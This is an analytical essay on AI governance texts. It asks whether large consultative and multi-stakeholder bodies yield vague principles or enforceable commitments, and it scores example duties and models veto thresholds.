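# Do large consultative bodies produce enforceable AI commitments or vague principles?

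## The question, the drafting bodies and how their size is counted

AI governance documents are texts in which governments, international organisations or companies set out how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. Hundreds exist, ranging from lists of values that nobody has to follow to laws that carry fines. The groups behind them also vary widely in size. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Nations brought its 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026 for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. By contrast, a bill on AI in an American state legislature can start with one member and a few aides.

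Many of these groups are consultative bodies, which give advice or comments on a text, whether or not they also decide what it says. Many are also multi-stakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society organisations and academics take part alongside governments. If such a body publishes only general principles, whether its size is the cause matters to anyone designing the next process, because the obvious remedy, inviting fewer people, has its own drawbacks.

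### Two claims about size

The common claim is that large bodies yield vague principles and small teams yield rules, because a sentence that nearly 200 governments can accept will probably require little of any of them. In *Minilateralism*, a classic statement of the case against large negotiations published in *Foreign Policy* magazine in 2009, Naím complained that big groups of countries had stopped reaching major agreements on pressing problems, and proposed including only the "smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". For trade that meant the G20, with 85 per cent of the world economy, and for climate the 20 largest polluters, with 75 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. Other countries could join later if they accepted the founding group's rules.

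The same idea now appears in AI policy. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026) presents small groups of countries or organisations as a way to make progress where wider cooperation has become difficult. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) expresses hope that smaller coalitions will prevent gridlock within the UN's AI process, but acknowledges that the process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

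Naím's percentages show that 20 governments could solve most of a problem if they agreed, but not that 20 governments agree more readily than 190. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI that put the United States' share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 per cent and China's at roughly 15 per cent. By Naím's rule, AI negotiations would therefore need only about two governments, but these two are rivals, so having fewer parties may not make agreement easier.

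The opposing claim is that wide consultation produces better informed rules, which firms are then readier to accept. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, argues in *Stakeholder engagement in regulation* that outside comments let officials test their assumptions and find alternatives, and that businesses that feel heard are more likely to comply. European Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen made a similar case when the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include large language models. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said in a statement quoted in the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that sent in comments, welcomes the drafters' use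 of its feedback.

Here too, the evidence is weaker than the claims based on it. The OECD's indicators score how governments consult on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average for primary laws rose from 2.0 in 2014 to 2.26 in 2024. These scores measure procedure, not whether the resulting rules were stricter or whether firms obeyed them. Virkkunen invited companies to sign the European Commission's AI code. Most large developers did, but Meta refused, saying the code restricts innovation, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

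Large forums can also be defended on grounds other than better drafting. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, bases the case for a UN process largely on legitimacy, arguing that it is the only platform where every country can help shape the rules. Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, ties part of that legitimacy to the prospect of concrete results, so the argument does not justify a forum that never produces any.

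Naím and the OECD disagree less than they seem to, because they are writing about different people. Naím wrote about governments whose consent an agreement needs, while the OECD is describing businesses and citizens who send comments to officials and have no vote on the outcome. A process could easily have thousands of commenters and very few deciders, and both claims might then be true of it. Testing either claim requires knowing which people to count and what sort of text they were producing.

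### The kinds of text

*Principles* are general statements of what AI should be like, such as transparent or fair. International organisations often issue them as "recommendations", a term with a technical meaning. UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1945) distinguishes recommendations, which the organisation's General Conference can adopt by a majority vote, from conventions, which need two-thirds. Member states must submit either kind to their competent authorities within a year, but this duty does not require them to do what a recommendation advises.

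A *declaration* is a political statement, usually from governments at the end of a summit. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) counts 28 participants that supported the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Companies make similar statements about their own conduct, under names such as "pledge" or "voluntary commitments". Principles, declarations and pledges are all soft law, meaning written norms that no court or regulator can enforce as such.

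A *code of practice* goes into more detail and tells a particular industry what steps to take. Some codes have no statute behind them, but the EU's code for general-purpose AI is backed by the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate this another way. Under Article 56 of the Act, the European Commission may also approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, and it may write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. A law like this, which gives a text legal consequences once the responsible body has adopted it, is a legal mandate.

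*Technical standards* are more detailed still. They specify a uniform way to do a job, such as testing a product or recording its faults. The AI Act relies heavily on "harmonised" standards, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes as operational rules from the European standardisation bodies. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has listed it in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

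A *treaty* binds the states that ratify it, which must then put it into effect at home. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes, and it applies to the people and companies within its reach whether or not they consented. The AI Act is a statute, although the EU calls it a "regulation".

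A label such as "treaty" or "voluntary code" indicates something about a text's legal force but rather little about its content, since a voluntary code can be more exact than a treaty.

### Four numbers that all pass for size

Suppose the owners of a block of flats want a new rule about noise. They ask 200 residents for comments, two people write the wording, the 80-member owners' association votes on it, and the landlord has to sign it. One could fairly say that the rule was made by 200 people, two, 80 or one, depending on whether one counts those who commented, drafted, voted or signed.

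AI documents raise the same difficulty, as four groups can be counted. The *people consulted* are those who had an opportunity to comment and used it. *Members* are the people, states or companies that belong to the body which adopts the text. *Drafters* write the text and choose which comments to accept. A *veto holder* is anyone whose refusal stops the text or leaves it without effect, including a company whose signature the text needs.

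A veto can exist without a formal rule. Natorski, drawing on an anonymous interview with a government representative, writes that the chairman of the talks on the OECD's 2019 AI recommendation steered them towards a framework that the United States could accept.

**The EU code.** The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting and that a separate public consultation drew almost 430 submissions. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says 13 independent experts wrote the final code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Different groups of these experts wrote each of the code's three chapters. Three chairs and six vice-chairs drafted the safety and security chapter, which has the longest list of duties, according to AI Frontiers' *How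 the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). That leaves four people for the transparency and copyright chapters.

Membership is harder to count. The thousand participants formed a "plenary", but it did not adopt anything. The nearest equivalent to a membership is the AI Board, on which each of the EU's 27 member states has a seat. The Board assessed the finished code with the Commission's AI Office.

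Formally, the Commission held a veto, because its AI Office could have found the code inadequate, and arguably the Board did too. In practice, the companies also held a partial veto. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they assumed, when drafting, that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the Act's duties for the most advanced models. Each of these could keep the code from applying to itself by declining to sign, though it would still have to obey the Act. By 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies had signed the whole code and xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

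UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Its drafting group had 24 independent experts from all the organisation's regions. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the consultation figures: more than 800 online responses, more than 500 participants in regional meetings, and about 500 in partner organisations' workshops. The total is around 1,800, though some people may have taken part twice and one response may represent a whole organisation. The consultation produced over 50,000 comments, so the apparent size of the process depends heavily on whether one counts drafters, participants or comments.

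UNESCO had 193 member states and counts all of them as having adopted the text, by acclamation. Far fewer worked on it. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) lists 48 member states that sent written comments on the experts' draft, and about 300 participants, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, at the negotiations that followed. The figure of 24 drafters is right only for the first draft. UNESCO's staff then spent two months incorporating the states' comments, and the delegates later considered more than 300 further amendments, so the group shaping the wording grew.

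No single state had a formal veto, because a recommendation needs only a majority vote. The negotiations at least partly support this. Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation, but a large majority disagreed and the proposal failed. The rapporteur wrote that the meeting had rejected it "by consensus" but recorded Russia's concern in the next sentence, so consensus evidently did not mean that everyone was satisfied.

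California's legislature passes ordinary bills by majority. It has 120 members, 80 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate, and a bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. If a senator and four aides write the bill, it has five drafters, at least until committees amend it. The number of people consulted depends mostly on whom the senator calls and who attends the hearings. As many as 39 Assembly members and 19 senators can vote no, and the law still applies to the people they represent. The governor can veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each house. Legislative leaders who control the calendar can also let a bill die without a vote, so in practice they hold a veto too.

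The ranking of these three bodies by size depends on what is counted. UNESCO's process consulted the most people and had the most members and drafters, although the gap between its 24 drafters and the EU code's 13 is smaller than people usually imagine between a world forum and an expert team. The parliament has more than four times as many members as the AI Board but perhaps the fewest drafters. The order reverses for veto holders, because a majority could pass the UNESCO text over any one objection, while each large AI company could decide for itself whether to adopt the EU code. The code can accurately be described as the work of 13 people or of 1,000.

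### Being consulted and deciding

Organisers like to announce the number of people consulted, but of the possible counts it is the least informative about who controlled the text. Participants had some control if they could do something when the drafters ignored their comments. Otherwise, they were only consulted.

Participants in the EU code's plenary could comment on the text but had no vote on it. Under the procedure in the European Commission's (2024) call for participants, they could speak in working-group meetings or send written comments within two weeks, and the chairs would then synthesise what they had received. After publication, the AI Office and the AI Board would judge whether the code was adequate, and the Commission would approve it or supply rules of its own. Companies that provide general-purpose models had better access than other participants, with separate workshops with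 the chairs in each drafting round, on the ground that the code was mainly for them. Article 56 makes a similar distinction. The AI Office may invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academia and other interested groups "may support the process". Better access probably gives providers some influence, but it does not give them a vote.

At UNESCO, the same person could be consulted one week and decide the next. Between the two formal sessions of 2021, 130 experts from 70 countries spent 12 days going through the amendments, but only the plenary had the power to decide. There, largely the same delegates then approved most of the paragraphs one by one. Any state could ask to reopen a point that the earlier meetings had settled, and some did. Consulting and deciding therefore differed in the delegates' role and its rules, which a list of names does not show.

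Natorski finds much the same division of labour across the international AI texts of the past decade. Companies, academics and civil society are typically consulted early and informally, while states keep the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation. Two cases show this especially clearly. More than 2,000 delegates came to the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint statement before it began. During the talks on the Council of Europe's treaty, states excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States. Attendance counts for those two processes would therefore include people who were absent when governments settled the wording. Natorski studies only intergovernmental texts, though, and the pattern may not hold for statutes or for promises that companies make among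 themselves.

### The documents

The table lists the main texts by date. The figures for the OECD, Bletchley, Council of Europe and Paris texts are Natorski's. Two entries are company pledges, one brokered by the White House in 2023 and one from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Two others are American state laws on developers of the most advanced models. A dash means there is no firm figure. "For itself" means a party can exempt itself from the text without stopping it from applying to the others.

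| Text | Date | Consulted | Members or signatories | Drafters | Veto holders | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI | April 2019 | — | 52 experts | — | — | Principles, non-binding |
| OECD Recommendation on AI | May 2019 | — | 47 adherents by 2024 | Informal expert group, then state committees | Any OECD member state | Principles, non-binding |
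| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | November 2021 | About 1,800 | 193 states | 24 experts (first draft) | No single state | Principles, non-binding |
| European harmonised standards for the AI Act | Requested 2023 | — | 34 national standards bodies | — | — | Voluntary, with legal effect once listed |
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | — | 7 companies at first | — | Each company, for itself | Company pledge |
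| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | — | 28 participants | — | Each signatory, for itself | Political declaration |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | — | 16 companies at first | — | Each company, for itself | Company pledge |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | 2024 | — | 46 member states, 11 other states and the EU in the talks | — | Each state, for itself | Treaty, binding on parties that ratify |
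| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | — | More than 60 countries | — | Each signatory, for itself | Political declaration |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | About 1,000 | 27 states on the AI Board | 13 experts | The Commission; each company, for itself | Voluntary, with a legal mandate |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | — | 120 legislators | One senator's office | Governor, subject to override | Statute |
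| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | — | 213 legislators | Sponsors' offices | Governor, subject to override | Statute |
| UN Global Dialogue, first session | July 2026 | Over 1,500 written submissions | 193 states | — | — | Summary of discussions, no negotiated text |

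## What makes a commitment specific, measurable and enforced

Two treaties can be equally binding even if one sets a date for ending production of a chemical and the other only calls for cooperation.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a way to describe such differences by separating three properties of a rule, each a matter of degree.

*Obligation* is the degree to which a text binds the parties it addresses. An unconditional legal duty ranks highest, a recommendation ranks near the bottom, and a statement that the text has no legal force ranks lowest.

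*Precision* is the degree to which a text specifies who must do what, by when, and how anyone will check it. Rules range from those that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to those so vague that nobody can tell whether an action complies.

*Delegation* is the degree to which someone other than the addressee interprets the text, checks compliance and imposes consequences. It ranges from binding court judgments to political bargaining.

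A national law that caps emissions of a pollutant usually ranks high on all three. Residents have to obey it, the cap is a number, and agencies and courts apply it.

### Binding but vague, exact but voluntary

Abbott and colleagues argue that the three properties can vary independently, and their examples mostly support this. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but its main commitments were general and no independent institution had authority to apply them. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed binding rules, but still gave outside bodies hardly any authority to apply them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West agreement on security and cooperation, was moderately precise, though its signatories declared that it was not legally binding. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is loosely worded but delegates strong authority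 to courts, which have worked out case by case what its ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade" means.

The independence has limits. A very detailed text leaves an outside body less to decide, which is why *The Concept of International Delegation* treats high precision as a possible sign of low delegation. In the 1998 negotiations on the International Criminal Court, the United States wanted exact definitions of each crime to limit the court's discretion. Abbott and colleagues note that a text with little legal force almost never comes with strong delegation, such as a court with real powers.

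AI rules show the same separation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it identifies were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the definitions were concentrated in guidance and strategy documents, so these jurisdictions tended to specify what they were regulating in texts that were not binding. Delegation was also weak, because almost no evaluation body had been given the power to act on its findings. The study leaves out the United States and China, so it does not cover the American state laws on advanced models.

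### Six questions

Scales from "low" to "high" are hard to apply consistently, and Abbott and colleagues concede that precision in particular is difficult to measure except roughly. Yes-or-no questions are cruder, but two readers are more likely to give the same answers. The six questions below cover the three dimensions, and each yes scores one point.

| Question | Dimension | Example of a yes | Example of a no |
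|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text name an addressee? | Precision | "Developers of general-purpose AI models" | "All stakeholders" |
| Is the verb mandatory? | Obligation | "Shall", "must", "commit to" | "Should", "may", "endeavour to" |
| Is the act or threshold measurable? | Precision | "Run every test on the attached list" | "Take adequate steps" |
| Is there a deadline? | Precision | "30 days before release" | "In a timely manner" |
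| Does an outsider check? | Delegation | A regulator, court or independent auditor | The addressee's own report |
| Is there a sanction? | Delegation | A fine or a ban on sale | Bad publicity |

A seventh mark, not counted in the score, records whether anyone has used the sanction. A duty is enforceable if an authority has the power to act on a breach, and enforced if the authority has used that power. The mark needs careful interpretation. A regulator may have issued no fines because every company complied, because the law is only months old, or because the regulator is timid or short of staff.

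The question about verbs measures a text's language, whereas Abbott and colleagues say an actor has an obligation only if the law binds it. A company that writes "we will test every model" in a blog post has used a mandatory verb without taking on a legal duty, so a text's legal status has to be recorded alongside its score.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, used a similar method to trace 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Zhu rated each commitment on a scale from "must" to "may", and counted a change as material if it altered the scope, the threshold, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the company would disclose, or the consequence. Two language models also coded a sample of 50, and agreed closely with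 Zhu on which commitments had changed and in which direction. No other human coded the commitments independently, so this agreement is better evidence that the instructions were clear than that the categories were right.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric to score what 16 companies had done about their promises, whereas the six questions score only the text. How exact a promise is does not determine whether a company keeps it.

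### One duty at five levels

The table shows versions of a hypothetical duty to test an AI model before releasing it, each stricter in form than the one before.

| Level | Wording | Questions with a yes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AI development should promote safety." | None | 0 |
| 2 | "Developers of general-purpose AI models should test them for serious risks." | Addressee | 1 |
| 3 | "Developers of general-purpose AI models shall test them for serious risks before release." | Addressee, verb, deadline | 3 |
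| 4 | "Developers of general-purpose AI models shall run every test on the attached list at least 30 days before release, and publish the results." | Addressee, verb, deadline, measurable act | 4 |
| 5 | As level 4, plus: "An independent auditor shall repeat the tests. The regulator may fine a developer up to 3 per cent of annual turnover for a missing or late test." | All six | 6 |

Level 1 doesn't require anyone in particular to act. Level 2 advises developers, but they break no rule by ignoring the advice. Level 3 imposes a real duty, but a developer could ask its model a few dozen questions the day before release and claim, with some justification, that it had tested for serious risks.

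This would no longer work at level 4, because a developer that ran only half the listed tests would be in breach and the published results would show it. But the text gives nobody the job of checking or the power to respond, so the duty is specific and measurable without being enforceable. Level 5 adds both, though the duty would still count as unenforced until the regulator fined someone.

Even at level 5, a company could release a model that had failed every test, because it only has to test the model and publish the results. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave this kind of strictness out of their definition, because a declaration and a statute can prescribe exactly the same conduct. They also leave out compliance, since a definition that included it could not be used to study whether firmer rules increase compliance.

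A precise rule can be less demanding than a vague one. In an example credited to the legal scholar Fred Schauer, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. A "drive slowly" sign would bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 would not slow them.

Two texts with the same total can also have opposite weaknesses, so it matters which questions a text fails as well as how many. A company pledge that names the company, uses a firm verb, lists the tests and sets a date scores 4. So does a statute requiring that developers "must act responsibly", under a regulator that can inspect and fine them. The pledge has no enforcer, and the statute is unclear about what developers must do. The six questions give precision half the points. Abbott and colleagues give most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision, so they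 would probably rank the statute higher.

### Phrases that empty a duty

A commitment can use a firm verb and say who must act, yet still require nothing because of a few qualifying words. For example, nine heads of state or government and the chief executives of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* in November 2026. In the text published by Government.nl (2026), developers commit to support the testing of their models by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

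"Where appropriate" leaves open whether the promise applies in a given case, and since the declaration appoints nobody else to decide, the developer decides. "Consistent with existing practices" arguably weakens the promise further, because a company that currently lets in no outside evaluators could cite that as its existing practice and continue. With both phrases in place, it is hard to describe any conduct that would clearly break the promise.

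The declaration's next sentence is firmer. It commits developers to put in place mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. That phrase also qualifies the commitment, but an outsider could establish whether a company controls the servers on which a model runs, whereas what is "appropriate" depends on who is judging. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and that the text sets no shared limits on risk.

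Treaties have long used similar devices, several of which Abbott and colleagues describe. Under the 1992 climate convention, states are to act on emissions after considering their own "priorities, objectives, and circumstances". Members of the International Monetary Fund are to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Other treaties have escape clauses, and it matters a great deal who judges whether they apply. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict some rights when this is "necessary in a democratic society", but a court supervises their use of the exception. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if the state itself judges that extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests.

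This suggests a scoring rule. A qualifying phrase changes a yes to a no if the addressee alone decides what it means, but the yes stands if a regulator or court can overrule the addressee. Under this rule, a voluntary declaration that includes "where appropriate" loses the point for a mandatory verb, while a statute with the same words may keep it if the regulator has authority to say what was appropriate.

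A duty can also be empty because it depends on a document that does not exist. The Paris signatories promise "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. In a country without such standards, there is nothing to comply with. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU, among the twenty jurisdictions they studied, placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

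### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between a *rule*, which sets an exact duty, and a *standard*, which sets a general duty that someone interprets later. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule, and "do not drive recklessly" is a standard. This legal sense of "standard" is nearly the opposite of the sense in "technical standard".

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between the two as an economic problem. The main difference is that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the right answer in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to guess how a court will read them, and the court then has to decide each case.

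Suppose, for illustration, that a precise testing rule costs $1 million to research and write, and $10,000 to apply to each model release. A general duty to test "adequately" costs only $100,000 to write, but lawyers and experts then spend $100,000 arguing over each release. The precise rule costs $900,000 more at the start but saves $90,000 per release, so it pays for itself after ten releases.

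How soon ten releases occur depends on how many companies the duty covers, and few companies develop the most advanced models. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter assumed about 5 to 15. If the rule goes out of date every year and costs as much to rewrite as it did to write, the ten releases have to happen within a single year. A technology with few developers and rapid change is therefore close to the worst case for precise rules, at least in the cost of writing and applying them.

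Kaplow's second point favours rules. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content they learn only after they act. A court's later verdict may be good enough for careless driving, but if an AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, a ruling after release that the developer had tested too little would come too late to prevent the harm.

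### When vagueness is deliberate

Not every vague sentence is a failure. Abbott and colleagues regard imprecision in treaties as generally deliberate and rarely the result of poor drafting. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, add that governments and firms often prefer softer arrangements, which have their own advantages.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the fullest version of this argument for AI. It accepts that specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but warns that they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. It therefore recommends that policymakers start mostly with mandatory high-level principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. This recommendation assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly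 understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that conflict with the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but gives little further guidance on what an evaluation should involve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) attributes the lack of detail to the field's speed and technical complexity, which would soon make detailed instructions obsolete. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) likewise treats the Act's codes of practice and its "sandboxes" for experimenting with AI systems as ways for regulators to learn from practitioners and adapt the rules.

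The argument is good where someone other than the party a commitment is addressed to fills in the detail. European competition law is an encouraging precedent. The 1957 Treaty of Rome banned price-fixing outright, which its drafters could identify in advance, and added a general ban on agreements that distort competition to cover cases they could not foresee. European courts and officials then developed detailed law from the general wording. Under the ozone treaties, governments returned after two years and wrote the precise rules themselves.

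Without an outside interpreter, the people a vague norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. In Zhu's data on developers free to rewrite their own commitments, 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75 per cent, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Some changes removed numbers. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of research and development, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024, but the next version referred only to acceleration "from historical rates".

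Those figures don't show bad faith. The 75 per cent leaves out the 173 new commitments companies added, and a specific number chosen early on may stop making sense as the technology changes. But companies could also have made their commitments more exact as they learned, and on balance the existing ones became looser. This is roughly what we would expect if developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, as *From Principles to Rules* assumes, and it supports the paper's case for close oversight.

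Close oversight is also the hardest part to provide. The same paper assumes that regulators currently have limited expertise and access to information, which is a reason not to let them write detailed rules but also to doubt that they can police general ones. The evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues examined mostly could not act on a bad result even if they understood it. Where oversight is this weak, deliberate vagueness leaves the developer in charge, even if the drafters intended otherwise.

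The EU is better placed because the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act lets providers choose the measures they consider "appropriate" and justify the choice, which helps the rules keep up with the technology but invites conflicting readings and complicates enforcement. A provider's justification stands until the regulator rejects it. Once the regulator rejected one, other providers would begin to learn what "appropriate" excludes.

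## Does the need for many to agree weaken a text?

Drafters also write vague sentences because not everyone would agree to firmer ones. This is probably the most common explanation for weak international texts, and it is the main reason to expect a large body to produce a weak text.

Imagine 50 governments negotiating how many safety tests an AI developer must run before releasing a model. Most would accept 20 tests, a few would accept 100, and one would accept only two. If the text needs all 50 signatures and sets the same number for everyone, it can't require more than two.

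The argument has four premises:

1. Members differ in the strictest text they would accept.
2. Any member can block the text.
3. Nobody can offer a reluctant member anything in return for accepting more.
4. The text puts the same duty on every member.

If all four conditions hold, the text can be no stricter than the least willing member allows. Adding a member can lower that limit if the newcomer is more reluctant than all the existing members, but it cannot raise the limit, because no newcomer can make the least willing member more willing.

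### Three sources of the argument

The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) quotes his conclusion that collective action will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law applies when all significant parties must agree and they judge the proposal only on its own merits, without deals linking it to other issues. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments and political pressure sometimes move a reluctant party, and added in 1998 that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases took effect although the United States had rejected it.

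In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock asked what proportion of a group should have to agree before it acts. They weigh two costs to each person. External costs are the harms a person expects from other people's decisions. These fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because, as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* explains in a chapter of the book, nobody will consent to a harm they can prevent. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise with the proportion required. The best rule minimises the sum of the two, so it often requires less than unanimity. The theory is more about the cost of reaching a decision than about what the decision says, but it does explain why states and companies hold on to their vetoes, which are the surest protection against rules they oppose.

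In George Tsebelis's theory, set out in a 2002 book, a *veto player* is anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Adding a veto player either makes change harder or has no effect, and change also becomes harder as the players' preferences move further apart. As Hovi and Sprinz point out, this differs from Underdal's law because vetoes protect whatever is already in place, including strict rules. In 1996–97 the United Kingdom and several other governments wanted to limit the powers of the European Court of Justice, but they failed because changing the treaties required unanimity. Similarly, any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the 1990 sanctions against Iraq, but once the sanctions were in force, any one permanent member could keep them in place.

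Most AI texts don't replace an earlier rule, so the two theories make similar predictions about them. Their predictions would differ for a later attempt to weaken a strict AI statute.

### Working out the numbers

Suppose we score strictness from 0, for a text that demands nothing, to 1, for the strictest text anyone has in mind. Each member's limit is the score of the strictest text it would accept. We assume for now that each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that knowing one member's limit would not help us predict another's.

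If all *n* members must agree, the expected limit of the least willing member is 1/(*n*+1). The chance that all *n* limits lie above a level *t* is (1−*t*)ⁿ, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives 1/(*n*+1). Equivalently, *n* random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n*+1 gaps of equal average length, and the least willing member's limit is at the end of the first gap.

If only *m* of the *n* members must agree, the text can be as strict as the *m*-th most willing member will accept. On average, that strictness is (*n*+1−*m*)/(*n*+1), and the table gives it for bodies of three sizes.

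| Who must agree | 5 members | 50 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Two-thirds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| More than half | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Going from 5 members to 1,000 removes more than 99 per cent of the expected strictness under unanimity but none under majority rule, where the outcome depends on the median limit. The expected value of that median is 0.5 whatever the size of the body (the figure for 50 members is 0.49 only because 50 is even and 26 must agree). Size therefore greatly reduces strictness only when all or very nearly all members must agree. For 193 states, the expected strictness is 0.005 if all must agree and about a third if two-thirds must.

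A large body under majority rule is also more predictable than a small one. The median of five members has a standard deviation of 0.19, so a small committee may well be much stricter or laxer than the population it came from. For 1,001 members, the standard deviation is less than 0.02.

These figures are all upper limits, because members may prefer a weaker text than the strictest one they would accept. Hovi and Sprinz show that the order of voting can then decide the outcome. Suppose two states would each accept either a lenient or a strict text rather than have none, but one prefers the lenient text and the other the strict one. The state that prefers the text put to the vote second will veto the first, knowing that the other state will then accept the second. The strict text therefore passes only if they vote on the lenient one first.

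### When members think alike

The least realistic assumption is that members' limits are independent. Allied governments tend to want similar things, and so do firms in the same business. If all members had exactly the same limit, the expected strictness would be 0.5, the same as for a single member, however many members there were.

In between, it helps to count blocs instead of members. If 193 states formed five blocs, each with a single position, the expected result under unanimity would be 1/6, or 0.17, instead of 0.005. If members differed only slightly, with every limit between 0.6 and 0.8, the expected result would be 0.63 for five members, 0.604 for 50 and 0.6002 for 1,000. The result would then depend far more on where the range begins than on the number of members.

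Large bodies are still more likely to include an outlier. Suppose that members mostly agree but each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing to accept any duty. A body of five has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one such member. For a body of 50 the chance is about 40 per cent, and for 1,000 it is nearly 100 per cent. A veto rule that rarely blocks duties in a body of five could therefore block them almost every time in a body of 1,000.

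### Can every member block?

International bodies often have majority rules on paper but tend to decide by unanimity or consensus. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of environmental regimes, the rules and institutions that govern problems such as whaling or air pollution. Unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of the rules that members actually used. Qualified majorities, such as two-thirds or three-quarters, made up 22 per cent of the formal rules but only 8 per cent of those in use. The second premise therefore fits practice better than it fits the formal rules, and applying the formula to an AI forum requires looking at how the forum actually decides as well as at its rules of procedure.

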